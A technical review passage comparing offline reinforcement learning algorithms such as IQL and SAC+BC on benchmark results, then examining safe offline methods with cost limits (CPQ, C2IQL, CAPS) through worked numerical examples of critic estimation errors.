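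*Comparing Model-free and Model-based Algorithms for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) summarises performance more cautiously. It pools the last 10% of evaluations from five seeds and reports their tenth percentile, because a practitioner has to stop training at some arbitrary point. Each evaluation is still an average of ten episodes, so a single disastrous episode can go unnoticed. For IQL and SAC+BC, reporting the worst episode as well would cover both kinds of instability.

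## Results when only reward counts

Without a cost limit, IQL is the safer choice for someone who has to use default settings on data that needs stitching. A well-tuned actor-critic with a BC term usually scores higher, especially when the log covers many different actions. On very long tasks, both do badly unless the critic uses different targets. Much of the evidence comes from methods closely related to SAC+BC.

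### The 2021 scores

D4RL, which Justin Fu and colleagues released in 2020, is a collection of logged datasets for simulated robots. Its normalised score is 0 for a random policy and 100 for an expert. On AntMaze, the score is the percentage of episodes in which the robot reaches the goal.

Kostrikov and colleagues compared IQL with other methods, including TD3+BC but not SAC+BC. TD3+BC's scores are only a rough guide to SAC+BC's, because TD3+BC has a deterministic actor and no entropy bonus. The table gives each method's total score for each group of datasets.

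| Datasets | Plain imitation | One-step improvement | TD3+BC | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine locomotion datasets | 466.7 | 684.6 | 677.4 | 692.4 |
| Two U-shaped mazes | 100.2 | 125.0 | 150.0 | 149.7 |
| Four larger mazes | 0.0 | 0.3 | 13.8 | 228.3 |

IQL and TD3+BC came close to a tie on the locomotion datasets. TD3+BC scored higher on seven of the nine, and IQL's lead in the total comes from the replay data for the hopping robot, where IQL scored 94.7 and TD3+BC scored 60.9. One-step improvement did about as well as either, and imitating only the best tenth of the trajectories reached a total of 666.2. These datasets contain many near-optimal trajectories, so they hardly test whether a method can plan over several steps.

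Fujimoto and Gu reported a total of 979.3 for TD3+BC, but that total covers fifteen datasets, so it can't be compared with 677.4.

IQL's total score across all six mazes was 378.0, and TD3+BC's was 163.8. The whole difference comes from the four larger mazes, because the two methods were level on the U-shaped ones.

Kostrikov and colleagues also tested IQL, but not TD3+BC, on a robot arm in a kitchen and on a many-jointed hand. In the kitchen, IQL scored 159.8 and imitation scored 154.5. With the hand, IQL scored 118.1 and imitation scored 104.5. More than half of the gain with the hand came from one dataset of people manipulating a pen, and every method scored close to zero on most of the other hand datasets. Neither result is a strong reason to prefer IQL to imitation on such data.

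### Why the larger mazes separated them

The larger mazes are the ones that need stitching. Imitation can't do this, and it scored zero on all four datasets.

TD3+BC should be able to, since it bootstraps over many steps as IQL does. The problem is probably its actor. Suppose half the recorded trajectories turn right at a junction (a = 1) and half turn left (a = −1). The goal is 100 steps away to the right and 120 to the left, every step gives a reward of −1, and γ = 0.99. Turning right is then worth about −63.4 and turning left about −70.1. With the AntMaze settings of τ = 0.9 and β = 10, IQL gives the right turns the maximum weight of 100 and the left turns almost none, so its policy turns right.

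For TD3+BC, the mean recorded action is 0 and the 2.5 rule sets λ to 2.5 / 66.7, or 0.037. A straight-line critic through the two values has a slope of 3.3, so the actor chooses 0.037 × 3.3 / 2, or about 0.06, and walks almost straight ahead. The critic ranks the two turns correctly, but the BC term is so strong that the ranking has little effect on the action.

Replacing 2.5 with 40 would make this actor turn fully right. But constants that large gave poor results in Choi and colleagues' locomotion experiments, so one default is unlikely to suit both kinds of data.

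The junction only illustrates a likely cause, because a real four-legged robot has several joints and a curved critic. ReBRAC's results support this explanation. Denis Tarasov and colleagues developed ReBRAC in 2023 by adding several practical improvements to TD3+BC, along with a second BC penalty inside the critic's target. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* collects scores in which ReBRAC totals 275.1 on the four larger mazes and IQL totals 228.3. An actor-critic with a BC term can therefore stitch, though not with the original TD3+BC recipe.

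### How much of the gap comes from AWR

IQL and TD3+BC learn values differently and also turn them into policies differently, so a gap between their final scores could come from either or both. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* separates the two effects by training a value function first and then fitting several policies to it.

The experiments tested two kinds of value function in each of eight environments, for a total of 16 settings. One value function was always trained with IQL. The other was trained with SARSA or, for tasks that specify a goal, with a contrastive method that learns which future states an action tends to lead to. The experiments compared three ways of getting a policy: AWR, training with a gradient through the critic plus a cloning term, and sampling actions from a cloned policy and keeping the one with the highest value. They also varied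 the amounts of data for the value function and the policy independently. This took 15,488 training runs, with eight seeds for each combination.

The gradient method beats or nearly ties with AWR in 15 settings. The one exception is a robot arm that works from camera images and uses IQL's values. The table shows ten of the settings, including this exception.

| Task | Value function | AWR | Gradient plus cloning | Best of sampled actions |
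|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged runner, exploratory data | IQL | 71 | 101 | 77 |
| Two-legged runner, exploratory data | SARSA | 78 | 131 | 89 |
| Large ant maze | IQL | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Large ant maze | SARSA | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Large ant maze with varying goals | IQL | 51 | 58 | 58 |
| Large ant maze with varying goals | Contrastive | 37 | 58 | 51 |
| Kitchen | IQL | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| Kitchen | SARSA | 79 | 83 | 73 |
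| Robot arm with camera | IQL | 23 | 20 | 14 |
| Robot arm with camera | Contrastive | 13 | 16 | 15 |

For the runner, changing the policy step raised the score by 30 or more, and SARSA's simpler values worked better than IQL's. In the large ant maze with a fixed goal, no policy step made SARSA's values work well. IQL's way of learning values is therefore useful when the data require stitching, but AWR leaves much of the information in those values unused when the data are broad.

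The paper gives three reasons for AWR's weakness. The first is that its average action can't fall outside the range of the recorded actions.

The second reason is that AWR learns from fewer records than the dataset contains, whereas the gradient method uses every state equally. A common measure of effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For the toy dataset with τ = 0.7, this is about 1.5 records instead of 3 at β = 3, and about 1 at β = 10. A greedier policy therefore learns from less data. In the goal-reaching maze with only 100,000 transitions, AWR overfitted severely at a high β.

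Finally, AWR's weights are always positive, so training slightly pushes up the probability of even very bad actions. Other actions recorded in the same state compete for that probability, but when each state occurs only once, a flexible network can memorise all the recorded actions, good and bad.

These results don't transfer directly to SAC+BC, because the study finished training the critic before it started training the actor. It also chose the best policy setting separately for each combination of data sizes, which is impossible without a simulator.

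Another experiment in the same paper tested IQL on data from expert policies with different amounts of random noise. Noisier data contained worse actions but covered more states, and performance generally improved with coverage. Someone who can still influence data collection may therefore get more from slightly flawed behaviour in many situations than from perfect behaviour in a few.

### Scaling rewards and penalising impossible actions

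In 2025, *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* introduced PARS, which makes two changes to TD3+BC. Both are meant to stop the critic's estimates from rising beyond the recorded actions, as the line 5 + a does in the invented dataset.

The first change multiplies all rewards by a large number and applies layer normalisation in the critic. The critic then has to fit larger differences between nearby actions, which makes it treat actions outside the data as less similar to recorded ones, so raising the value of a recorded action raises the values further out by less. The second change trains the critic to output the lowest possible value for actions 100 to 1,000 times beyond the allowed range. This helps make the critic's values fall as actions move away from the data. The wide gap keeps the penalty from distorting the values of allowed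 actions.

The paper also tried both changes on IQL, with rewards multiplied by 1,000. The scores are averages over five seeds.

| AntMaze dataset | IQL | IQL with scaling | IQL with scaling and penalty | PARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped, varied starts and goals | 66.5 | 83.0 | 81.1 | 89.9 |
| Large | 45.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 | 84.8 |
| Ultra, larger still | 13.3 | 36.6 | 37.3 | 66.4 |

The penalty made almost no difference to IQL, as expected, since IQL never evaluates unrecorded actions during training. Scaling helped on all three datasets. The paper suggests that a more expressive critic also estimates recorded actions better. Another possible cause is that such large rewards make AWR imitate only actions with a positive advantage, unless the code corrects for this.

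PARS stayed ahead by about 7 points on the smallest maze and 29 on the largest. The paper attributes this to the policy step, since TD3+BC can use good actions between or just beyond the recorded ones. PARS also uses four critics on these mazes, so the policy step may not explain the whole gap.

Averages over larger groups of D4RL datasets point the same way.

| Datasets | TD3+BC | IQL | ReBRAC | PARS |
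|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight ant mazes | 20.5 | 50.7 | 60.6 | 81.6 |
| Eight robotic-hand datasets | 64.7 | 69.3 | 75.0 | 79.9 |
| Twelve locomotion datasets | 58.2 | 59.9 | 71.0 | 77.3 |

The advantage of a tuned BC term over IQL extends beyond mazes. However, ReBRAC fails on one of the two ultra mazes, where it scores 0.8 and IQL scores 14.2.

### A billion transitions

Park and colleagues tested whether either algorithm works when given a large enough dataset, as it should if missing data were the only obstacle. They used four of the hardest tasks in OGBench, a newer benchmark of simulated robots. In one task, a robot arm rearranges eight cubes. In two others, it solves the puzzle Lights Out with 20 or 24 buttons, where pressing a button also switches its neighbours. In the fourth, a humanoid walks through a giant maze. The agent must reach whichever goal it is given and is rewarded only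 for getting there.

Scripted policies generated the data by moving random cubes, pressing random buttons or wandering through the maze. The datasets had 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion transitions, the largest about 1,000 times the usual size. To remove other difficulties, Park and colleagues gave the agents exact positions instead of images and left out test goals that might require behaviour far from the data. On easier versions with two cubes or 16 buttons, the algorithms generally improved with more data, which suggests that the scripts covered enough useful behaviour.

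The main comparison included IQL, SAC+BC, contrastive reinforcement learning and plain imitation with a more flexible policy. IQL trained its policy using a gradient through the critic and a cloning term instead of advantage-weighted regression (AWR), so AWR can't explain its results. Each method trained for 5 million steps with four seeds.

None of the methods solved all four tasks, even with a billion transitions, and all failed completely on the eight-cube task. On the other tasks, success rates often stopped improving well below 100%. SAC+BC had been the best method on the two easier tasks, but it did not solve the hard ones.

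Park and colleagues then enlarged SAC+BC 35-fold, to 591 million parameters. This helped somewhat on some tasks, but performance still levelled off or fell, and each run took eight days. Transformers, a more expressive policy and stronger regularisation did not solve the problem either. Training five times longer helped in the humanoid maze but made no significant difference elsewhere.

### Errors that add up over the horizon

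One change to the critic's target worked much better than all of these. In n-step SAC+BC, the target adds up n recorded rewards before it uses another estimate:

y = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿ Q̂(sₙ, ã),

where sₙ is the state n steps later and ã is the actor's action there. With the same networks and otherwise the same training objectives, this greatly improved the results on many of the tasks, including the level they reached with the most data.

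Park and colleagues attribute the improvement to a shorter chain of targets between a state and a distant goal, because errors build up along the chain. If every link adds an error of 0.01 in the same direction and there is no discounting, ordinary targets accumulate an error of about 41 over 4,096 steps. Targets that span 64 steps need only 64 links and accumulate an error of 0.64.

Park and colleagues tested this explanation on a simulated combination lock. The agent moves through a row of states, choosing between two actions in each, and a wrong choice sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the end. They trained DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, with one-step and 64-step targets on locks of 256 to 4,096 states. As the locks got longer, performance fell faster with one-step targets than with 64-step targets. Both critics matched their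 own targets about equally well, but the one-step critic was much further from the true values, and its errors grew with distance from the end. Values far from the end can therefore be inaccurate even when the training loss is low.

The lock also shows how horizon error differs from extrapolation error, because its datasets covered both actions in every state and so no action was out-of-distribution. Extrapolation error can be huge after a single target, whereas horizon error consists of many small mistakes on actions the data cover. A stronger BC term or a return to recorded actions reduces extrapolation error but does not shorten the chain of targets. The two errors are harder to separate on the robot tasks, where SAC+BC's actor can still propose poorly supported actions.

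IQL also adds its own bias, because its values fade with distance from the goal, as in the corridor example. At τ = 0.7, this fading would remove nearly all of the signal from a goal hundreds of cells away.

Longer targets also have a drawback, because they work well only if the recorded actions within each stretch of n steps were good. In the looping dataset, the best plan is to repeat action 0.5, which is worth 5.5. With n = 2, however, the second action comes from the log, and two times out of three it ends the episode. Even if the agent then acts as well as its estimates allow, the two-step value of action 0.5 is only 4.92, below the 5 for action 0. The critic therefore rates the wrong action higher, even though its estimates contain no extrapolation error.

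Longer targets also vary more, because they include the randomness of several steps. Kang and Kwon (2026), in *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments*, compared purposeful and exploratory data from a large ant maze. With n-step targets, success fell on the exploratory data, much more for a flexible flow-based policy than for ReBRAC. Their method predicts a distribution of returns and favours actions with high, consistent returns. For SAC+BC, whose policy is also a simple Gaussian, n-step targets are worth trying first on logs where short stretches of behaviour are mostly sensible.

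Shortening the chain of value updates was not enough for the eight-cube task. The methods that made progress there also split the policy in two, with one part choosing an intermediate goal and the other choosing actions to reach it. Park and colleagues' method, SHARSA, does this and uses SARSA to learn values over long stretches. It was the only method with meaningful success on all four tasks, though it didn't master them. Replacing SARSA with IQL's expectile losses did not improve the results.

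### Scores from 2026

Recent papers rarely report new results for plain IQL, so a recent table doesn't mean that anyone has recently tuned or rerun it. *Aligning Few-Step Generative Models by Amortizing Sample-based Variational Inference* (2026) takes its IQL and ReBRAC scores from an earlier paper. The PARS comparison also largely reuses earlier scores, and its IQL scores on the six original ant mazes are identical to those from 2021.

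Li and Levine (2026), in *Q-Learning with Adjoint Matching*, ran ReBRAC on 50 OGBench tasks with 12 seeds and gave most methods the same ten-critic setup. They left out plain IQL but included IFQL, a version of IDQL that draws several actions from a flow policy and runs the one with the highest value. ReBRAC averaged 40 and IFQL 34. ReBRAC led in the large ant maze, 94 to 36, while IFQL led in the large humanoid maze, 24 to 17, and in a task with several household objects, 84 to 65. IFQL's more flexible policy may account for part of its lead in those tasks, so these scores are weak evidence about IQL's values alone. A method that used advantage-weighted imitation with a flow policy averaged only 8. Li and Levine's own methods, which use the critic's gradient to train a flow policy, averaged 44 to 46.

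*ReBRAC-v2* (Tarasov and Katzschmann, 2026), a descendant of TD3+BC, has the highest reported scores. It averages 74.8 across ten groups of OGBench tasks, against 52.3 for the next-best method, and 90.2 on the D4RL ant mazes. The 74.8 is not directly comparable with Li and Levine's 46 because the groups of tasks differ.

ReBRAC-v2 still trains its actor to raise the critic's estimate while staying near the recorded actions, and still divides the critic's term by the mean absolute Q. Almost everything else is new. The actor is a normalising flow, and four larger critics predict probabilities for ranges of values. Training starts with 100,000 steps of pure imitation and 200,000 steps for the critics alone, so the actor never learns from a random critic. At deployment, the program samples 32 actions, improves each with two gradient steps and runs the one with the highest estimate from the most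 pessimistic critic.

A plain SAC+BC run will score far below these results. Tarasov and Katzschmann tried about 600 configurations on six tasks to find the shared recipe, then chose the weights of the BC terms from a grid of 16 combinations. Both searches used simulator scores, which are not available to someone who has only logged data.

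## Adding a cost limit to either algorithm

IQL and SAC+BC maximise reward and ignore costs. If the log also records a cost c for every step, a programmer can use one of four main methods to keep an episode's expected total cost below a limit κ. They can train only on trajectories that stayed within the limit, subtract a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward, adjust that multiple during training instead, or reject costly actions when the policy runs.

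Most of these methods need an estimate of future cost, which can be wrong for unseen actions, just as an estimate of reward can. Suppose the three recorded actions in the invented dataset lead to future costs of 9, 8 and 7, and the cost critic is the line 8 − 2a, which fits all three. At a = 1 the critic predicts a cost of 6, but the robot falls over, which costs 10.

| Action | In the dataset? | True future cost | Cost critic's estimate |
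|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | yes | 9 | 9 |
| 0 | yes | 8 | 8 |
| 0.5 | yes | 7 | 7 |
| 1 | no | 10 | 6 |

The most dangerous action in the table has the lowest estimate.

### Training on safe trajectories only

The simplest approach is to delete every trajectory whose total cost exceeds κ and run IQL or SAC+BC on the rest. This is a good first baseline because it needs no cost critic and so avoids errors in estimating cost.

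The main drawback of deleting unsafe trajectories is that they often contain the best-rewarded actions. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built datasets for three simulated robots in which half the transitions came from a safe policy with low reward and half from an unsafe policy with high reward. Deleting the unsafe half leaves only the low-reward policy's data to learn from. A method that keeps both halves can combine the harmless parts of the unsafe trajectories with the safe ones.

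If a = 1 appears in the log only in trajectories that broke the limit, deleting them also removes the evidence that this action leads to a fall. The reward critic then goes back to estimating the action's value at 6, and a SAC+BC actor can move towards it.

Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, describe a related problem in logs that contain no violations. Suppose a supervisor stops a robot whenever it is about to hit something. The last recorded state has no cost, but the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle. An algorithm trained only on these records treats that state as safe.

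A new limit also means a new selection of trajectories and another training run.

### A fixed price on cost

The second approach replaces the reward with r − pc, where p is the penalty per unit of cost c. Either algorithm can then run otherwise unchanged. A single critic learns the combined value, and IQL's expectile favours the best combination of reward and cost.

The difficulty is choosing p, because the limit does not determine it. Suppose three policies are possible and κ = 20.

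| Policy | Reward | Cost | Reward minus cost at p = 0.5 | Reward minus cost at p = 1 | Reward minus cost at p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 40 | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| Medium | 78 | 20 | 68 | 58 | 48 |
| Slow | 70 | 10 | 65 | 60 | 55 |

The medium policy is the best one within the limit, but no value of p selects it. The fast policy scores highest when p is below 1 but exceeds the limit, and the slow policy scores highest when p is above 1. Without an environment to test in, a programmer may not know which of these two policies the training has produced.

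Subtracting a cost penalty from the critic can also upset its balance with the BC term. In the invented dataset, the 2.5 rule gave λ = 0.5 and the actor chose 0.25. With a penalty weight of p = 0.5, the combined critic is (5 + a) − 0.5(8 − 2a), or 1 + 2a. The subtraction lowers the critic's mean absolute value on the recorded actions from 5 to 1, so λ rises to 2.5. The slope also doubles, so the actor goes to the boundary at a = 1 and the robot falls over, although the penalty was meant to make it safer. Anyone who uses the 2.5 rule with a cost penalty should check λ again after adding the penalty.

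The errors in the two estimates also add up. At a = 1 the combined estimate is 3, while the true value is 0 − 0.5 × 10 = −5. The combined estimate is 8 too high, compared with 6 for the reward estimate alone.

### A price that adjusts during training

A Lagrange multiplier is a price that the program adjusts as it trains. After each policy update, the program estimates the policy's cost and sets

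p ← max(0, p + step size × (estimated cost − κ)).

The penalty weight p increases while the estimated cost is above the limit κ and decreases while it is below, so there is no need to search for p.

An agent that can interact with its environment can measure the cost it incurs, but offline, the estimate comes from the cost critic. Suppose the limit κ is 8 and the policy chooses a = 1. The true cost is 10, but the critic's estimate is 6. Because the estimate is below the limit, p falls, eventually to zero, and the policy stops taking cost into account even though it exceeds the limit.

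This method has a further problem with IQL, whose cost critic does not depend on the current policy. Raising p changes the first action in the estimate but not the behaviour assumed afterwards. The estimated cost may therefore fall by less than the real cost does, and the program may keep raising p.

Multipliers can also interfere with each other. Xu and colleagues tested a version of BEAR with one multiplier for the cost limit and another for the distance from the data. The two multipliers rose in turn, until the reward had little influence on the policy. Xu and colleagues argue that the two constraints can be incompatible when the log contains unsafe behaviour, because a policy that matches such a log will be unsafe too. The BC term in SAC+BC conflicts with a cost limit in a similar way, since it pulls the actor towards every recorded action, including the costly ones.

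### The cost critic in each algorithm

In SAC+BC, the cost critic's target has the same form as the reward critic's, with c in place of r:

y = c + γQ̂ᶜ(s′, ã′).

The actor chooses ã′, so the target can contain an underestimate. If the actor chooses a = 1 in s′ and γ = 0.9, the target for a zero-cost transition into s′ is 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 instead of the true value of 9.

Taking the smaller of two critics' estimates, the usual precaution for rewards, makes this worse. Xu and colleagues use it for their reward critics but not for the cost critic, because it would tend to underestimate costs. The equivalent precaution for costs would be to take the larger estimate, but that wouldn't help if both critics were the line 8 − 2a.

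Costs are never negative, so any clearly negative estimate is wrong, and a program can replace it with zero. This stops the estimates from falling without limit, but it doesn't detect an estimate of 6 that should be 10.

IQL's cost critic uses only recorded actions, so the estimate of 6 at a = 1 can't enter a target. IQL's two losses stay the same, except that c replaces r and the networks are a cost critic Qᶜ and a state-value network Vᶜ. *FAWAC* (2024), a safe offline method based on advantage-weighted regression, and Chemingui and colleagues both adapt IQL in this way. Choosing τ takes more thought than it did for rewards.

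### Which expectile is cautious

With rewards, a τ above 0.5 moves V towards the best recorded action, but the same formula applied to costs moves Vᶜ towards the recorded action with the highest cost. These are the results if the three actions in the table are equally common.

| τ | Vᶜ | What it approximates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.27 | the lowest recorded cost, 7 |
| 0.3 | 7.69 | a policy that favours cheaper actions |
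| 0.5 | 8.00 | the behaviour policy |
| 0.7 | 8.31 | a policy that favours more expensive actions |
| 0.9 | 8.73 | the highest recorded cost, 9 |

A τ above 0.5 is therefore cautious, and a τ near 0 approximates the lowest cost that the recorded actions can achieve. The effect of τ is small for a single step but grows over many. Suppose that in every state half the recorded actions cost 1 and half cost 0, and that γ = 0.99. Vᶜ is then τ / (1 − γ), which is 70 at τ = 0.7 and 30 at τ = 0.3, although always choosing the zero-cost action would give a total cost of 0.

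Whether a low or high τ is better depends on how the program uses the estimate. If it rejects any action after which the rest of the episode can't stay within the limit, it needs the lowest achievable future cost, and a high τ makes it reject too many actions. But a low τ gives more weight to estimates that are too low by chance. For example, if two actions have a true cost of zero and each estimate is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, the 0.3-expectile of the two estimates is −0.2 on average.

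Published methods differ on this point. Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reverse the difference inside the expectile loss, from Qᶜ − Vᶜ to Vᶜ − Qᶜ, and keep the parameter above 0.5. They say the asymmetry discourages underestimating costs. As printed, however, the formula penalises Vᶜ more for being above Qᶜ than below it, which moves Vᶜ towards the lowest recorded cost. A setting of 0.7 in their formula is the same as τ = 0.3 in the table. Xue and colleagues deliberately use an equivalent reversal to approximate a minimum over actions.

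For both rewards and costs, CAPS lists τ = 0.7 on most tasks and 0.5 on the MetaDrive driving tasks. The effect of 0.7 on the cost estimate depends on whether the program trains on c or −c. The 0.7-expectile of −c is the negative of the 0.3-expectile of c, so in the last example, training on −c would make Vᶜ represent a cost of 30 instead of 70.

The paper describes training Qᶜ by "defining the rewards as costs", which could mean using either positive or negated costs. The printed formulas use positive costs throughout, which suggests the cautious reading, but the released code could negate the costs for training and restore the sign later. This sign is worth checking first when reproducing the results. For the driving tasks the sign makes no difference, because the 0.5-expectile is an ordinary mean.

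### How C2IQL estimates costs

An upper or lower expectile of the costs describes a policy that chooses actions by cost alone. A policy that also takes reward into account will have a different cost. C2IQL (Liu, Li and Zhang, 2025), a method for safe offline learning, addresses this mismatch. It extends IQL's implicit update of the reward values to constrained problems, then estimates costs under the same implicit policy as the rewards.

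Even without a constraint, an expectile of the costs can differ from the average cost of the policy that IQL's reward values imply. In the invented dataset, the reward values at τ = 0.7 are 4.5, 5 and 5.5, which imply a policy that takes the three actions with probabilities of 23%, 23% and 54%. If the actions' future costs were 12, 2 and 4, this policy's average cost would be 5.4, while the 0.7-expectile of the costs would be 7.8 and the 0.3-expectile would be 4.6.

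Some mismatch can remain because the policy that AWR extracts differs from the implied one. With β = 3, AWR's weights on the same three actions give an average cost of about 4.0. *AlignIQL* (2024) treats aligning the two policies as a constrained optimisation problem.

C2IQL also deals with discounting. The limit κ applies to the undiscounted sum of costs, but a critic with γ = 0.99 gives little weight to costs hundreds of steps away. If a policy incurs a cost of 0.02 per step for 1,000 steps, its total cost is 20, but the discounted value at the start is about 2.

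A program that adds the critic's discounted estimate to the cost so far can therefore exceed the limit. Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps, a fast policy costs 0.1 per step, a careful one costs 0.01, and the limit is 20. With correct totals, the program can run the fast policy for 111 steps and finish at 20 with the careful one. The discounted estimate for the careful policy is only 1, so the program switches after about 190 steps, when the cost has reached 19. The remaining 810 steps add another 8, for a total of about 27.

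Liu and colleagues add a model that reconstructs the undiscounted cost from the discounted values. A cruder correction assumes that costs are spread evenly over an episode of T steps and multiplies the limit by (1 − γᵀ) / (T(1 − γ)). For T = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, this changes a limit of 20 to 2.

C2IQL also conditions the policy on the limit, so one trained policy can serve several limits. This works only if the policy generalises correctly from one limit to another. *Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* also conditions on the limit, and notes that unfamiliar states and actions can lead to violations or excessive caution.

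### How CPQ marks unfamiliar actions as unsafe

In the same paper, Xu and colleagues introduced constraints penalised Q-learning (CPQ), an actor-critic algorithm like SAC+BC. CPQ lets the actor propose unrecorded actions but raises the estimated cost of those that look out-of-distribution.

To find them, CPQ first trains a conditional variational autoencoder on the log. This network compresses each action, given its state, into a few numbers that follow a standard normal distribution for typical actions. During training, CPQ samples several actions from the actor and encodes each one. It counts an action as out-of-distribution if the KL divergence of its encoding from the standard normal exceeds a threshold d.

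The cost critic then minimises

E[(Qᶜ(s, a) − y)²] − α E[Qᶜ(s, a_out)],

where a_out stands for the flagged actions. The first term is the ordinary loss on recorded actions, and the second pushes up the estimates for flagged ones. The program adjusts α so that the push stops once those estimates reach 1.5 times the limit.

The reward critic uses the target

y = r + γ 1(Qᶜ(s′, ã′) ≤ κ) Q̂ʳ(s′, ã′),

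in which the indicator 1(·) equals 1 if the estimated cost is within the limit and 0 otherwise. The actor maximises the reward estimate multiplied by the same indicator. An action that looks costly or unfamiliar therefore counts as worth nothing. This is pessimistic only if rewards are never negative, as Xu and colleagues assume. If every step gives a reward of −1 until the goal, zero is the best possible value, and the rule would attract the policy to unsafe actions.

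With a limit of 8 in the invented dataset, CPQ would raise the cost estimate at a = 1 from 6 to 12 and so reject that action. But raising this estimate can also change the estimates for neighbouring actions. A straight line fitted to the costs 9, 8, 7 and 12 gives 9.4 at a = 0.5, so the safest recorded action now looks unsafe. At a = −0.5 it gives 7.8, so an action with a real cost of 9 looks safe. A neural network is more flexible than a line, but Xu and colleagues also found that the raised values spread to actions near the edge of the data. Their early attempts to use this distorted critic with a Lagrange multiplier did not work well, so CPQ uses it only to classify actions as safe or unsafe.

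Xu and colleagues tested CPQ on the three half-safe datasets, with motor torque as the cost. It earned more reward than the Lagrangian versions of BCQ and BEAR and stayed within the limit. Its costs were sometimes well below the limit, which they attribute to the autoencoder wrongly flagging ordinary actions. In the wider tests by Chemingui and colleagues, CPQ often broke the limit.

CPQ also compares each estimate of future cost with the full limit, regardless of how much cost the episode has already accumulated. With a limit of 20 and 12 already accumulated, it would still accept an action with an estimated future cost of 10.

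### How CAPS chooses actions

Constraint-adaptive policy switching (CAPS) does not use the cost limit during training. Chemingui and colleagues designed it for limits that change after training, such as the battery charge available to a crop-spraying drone. CAPS trains one policy for high reward and another for low cost, then selects one of their actions at every step.

Training produces a reward critic Qʳ and a cost critic Qᶜ, along with a reward policy and a cost policy. The policies share a network body that processes the state, and each has its own output head. In the IQL version, both heads imitate recorded actions, with weights exp(βAʳ) for the reward head and exp(−βAᶜ) for the cost head, where Aʳ and Aᶜ are the reward and cost advantages. In the SAC+BC version, the reward head maximises Qʳ and the cost head maximises −Qᶜ, each with the entropy bonus and the BC term.

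The program also needs the observed cost at every step while the policy runs. With two heads, the whole deployment procedure is short.

```
spent = 0
for each step of the episode:
    candidates = [reward head's action, cost head's action]
    allowed = candidates with spent + Qc(s, a) ≤ κ

    if allowed is not empty:
        run the allowed action with the highest Qr(s, a)
    else:
        run the candidate with the lowest Qc(s, a)

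    spent = spent + observed cost
```

The filter checks whether the episode can still finish within the cost limit κ if the program takes this action now and follows the cost head afterwards. The reward head can therefore act for as long as the cost head could still keep the total cost below κ. The selection rule is a heuristic, because Qʳ is calculated as if the reward head will stay in control, which may not happen. If neither action passes the filter, the fallback limits any excess over κ.

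Changing κ affects only the comparison in the filter, so it doesn't require retraining. On the HalfCheetah task, training took about 24 minutes for the two-headed IQL version and about 44 minutes for the SAC+BC version on an A40 graphics card.

CAPS can also have extra heads, trained on Qʳ − pQᶜ or the equivalent advantages. With four heads, the middle two use p = 0.67 and p = 1.33. These heads have no critic of their own, so nobody knows exactly what trade-off each one makes. Chemingui and colleagues preferred two heads because that was simpler, and because eight brought little benefit and occasionally pushed the cost above the limit. With more heads, the filter is more likely to pass an action whose cost the critic underestimates.

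Chemingui and colleagues also tried fitted Q evaluation on each finished head. Replacing only the reward critic made little difference, but evaluating costs this way made CAPS much too cautious. In one task where a car drives in a circle, the normalised reward fell from 0.69 to 0.18. They suspect estimation errors, but part of the drop may occur because the new cost critic for the reward head estimates the cost of letting that head control the rest of the episode. That could exceed the limit even when using the head for a single step would not.

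### When the filter relies on a wrong estimate

Suppose the cost limit is 20 and the episode has already accumulated a cost of 12, so 8 remains. The reward head outputs a = 1 and the cost head outputs a = 0.5.

| | Reward head, a = 1 | Cost head, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| True future cost | 10 | 7 |
| Total with an accurate critic | 22, rejected | 19, allowed |
| Total with the line 8 − 2a | 18, allowed | 19, allowed |
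| Reward critic's estimate | 6 | 5.5 |

With an accurate critic, CAPS runs the cost head's action and the episode ends at 19. With the straight-line critic, both actions pass, and CAPS chooses a = 1 because its estimated reward is higher. The robot falls over, earns no reward and finishes at 22. If the critic had erred in the other direction, CAPS would have rejected a safe action and lost only some reward.

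The observed cost can correct such mistakes if they develop slowly. When costs arrive one unit at a time, `spent` rises and the filter soon hands control to the cost head, but this doesn't help once the robot is already falling.

SAC+BC is especially vulnerable because its cost head is trained to favour actions with low cost estimates. The printed CAPS objective gives Q and the BC term equal weight. Without the entropy bonus, the cost head's optimum is the mean recorded action plus half the slope of −Qᶜ, or 0 + 2/2 = 1. The cost head then outputs the action that makes the robot fall over, so the fallback offers no protection.

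IQL's heads would stay within the recorded range here. With β = 3, the cost head's mean action is about 0.47. But the filter evaluates Qᶜ at the actions the heads output, so IQL's rule of evaluating only recorded actions no longer holds at deployment. In the obstacle example, suppose steering to −0.8 or 0.8 has a cost of 2 and hitting the obstacle has a cost of 10. A critic fitted to the two recorded actions predicts a cost of 2 at action 0, which an IQL head may output by averaging them. If the remaining cost limit is 8, the filter allows action 0 even though it hits the obstacle and exceeds the limit.

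A program could make the filter stricter by using the larger of two cost estimates, subtracting a safety margin from κ, or rejecting actions too far from the nearest recorded one. The distance check would catch both the a = 1 example and the obstacle example, where the two critics might give the same wrong estimate. The printed CAPS procedure includes none of these precautions, and each would also reject some good actions.

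### What the safety theorem proves

Chemingui and colleagues prove a bound on the cost of an idealised version of CAPS. Let Vᶜₜ(s) be the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve from step t to the final step T, and let Qᶜₜ(s, a) be the lowest expected cost after taking action a first. The cost before step t is C. The theorem applies to any policy whose action always satisfies

Qᶜₜ(s, a) ≤ max{Vᶜₜ(s), κ − C}.

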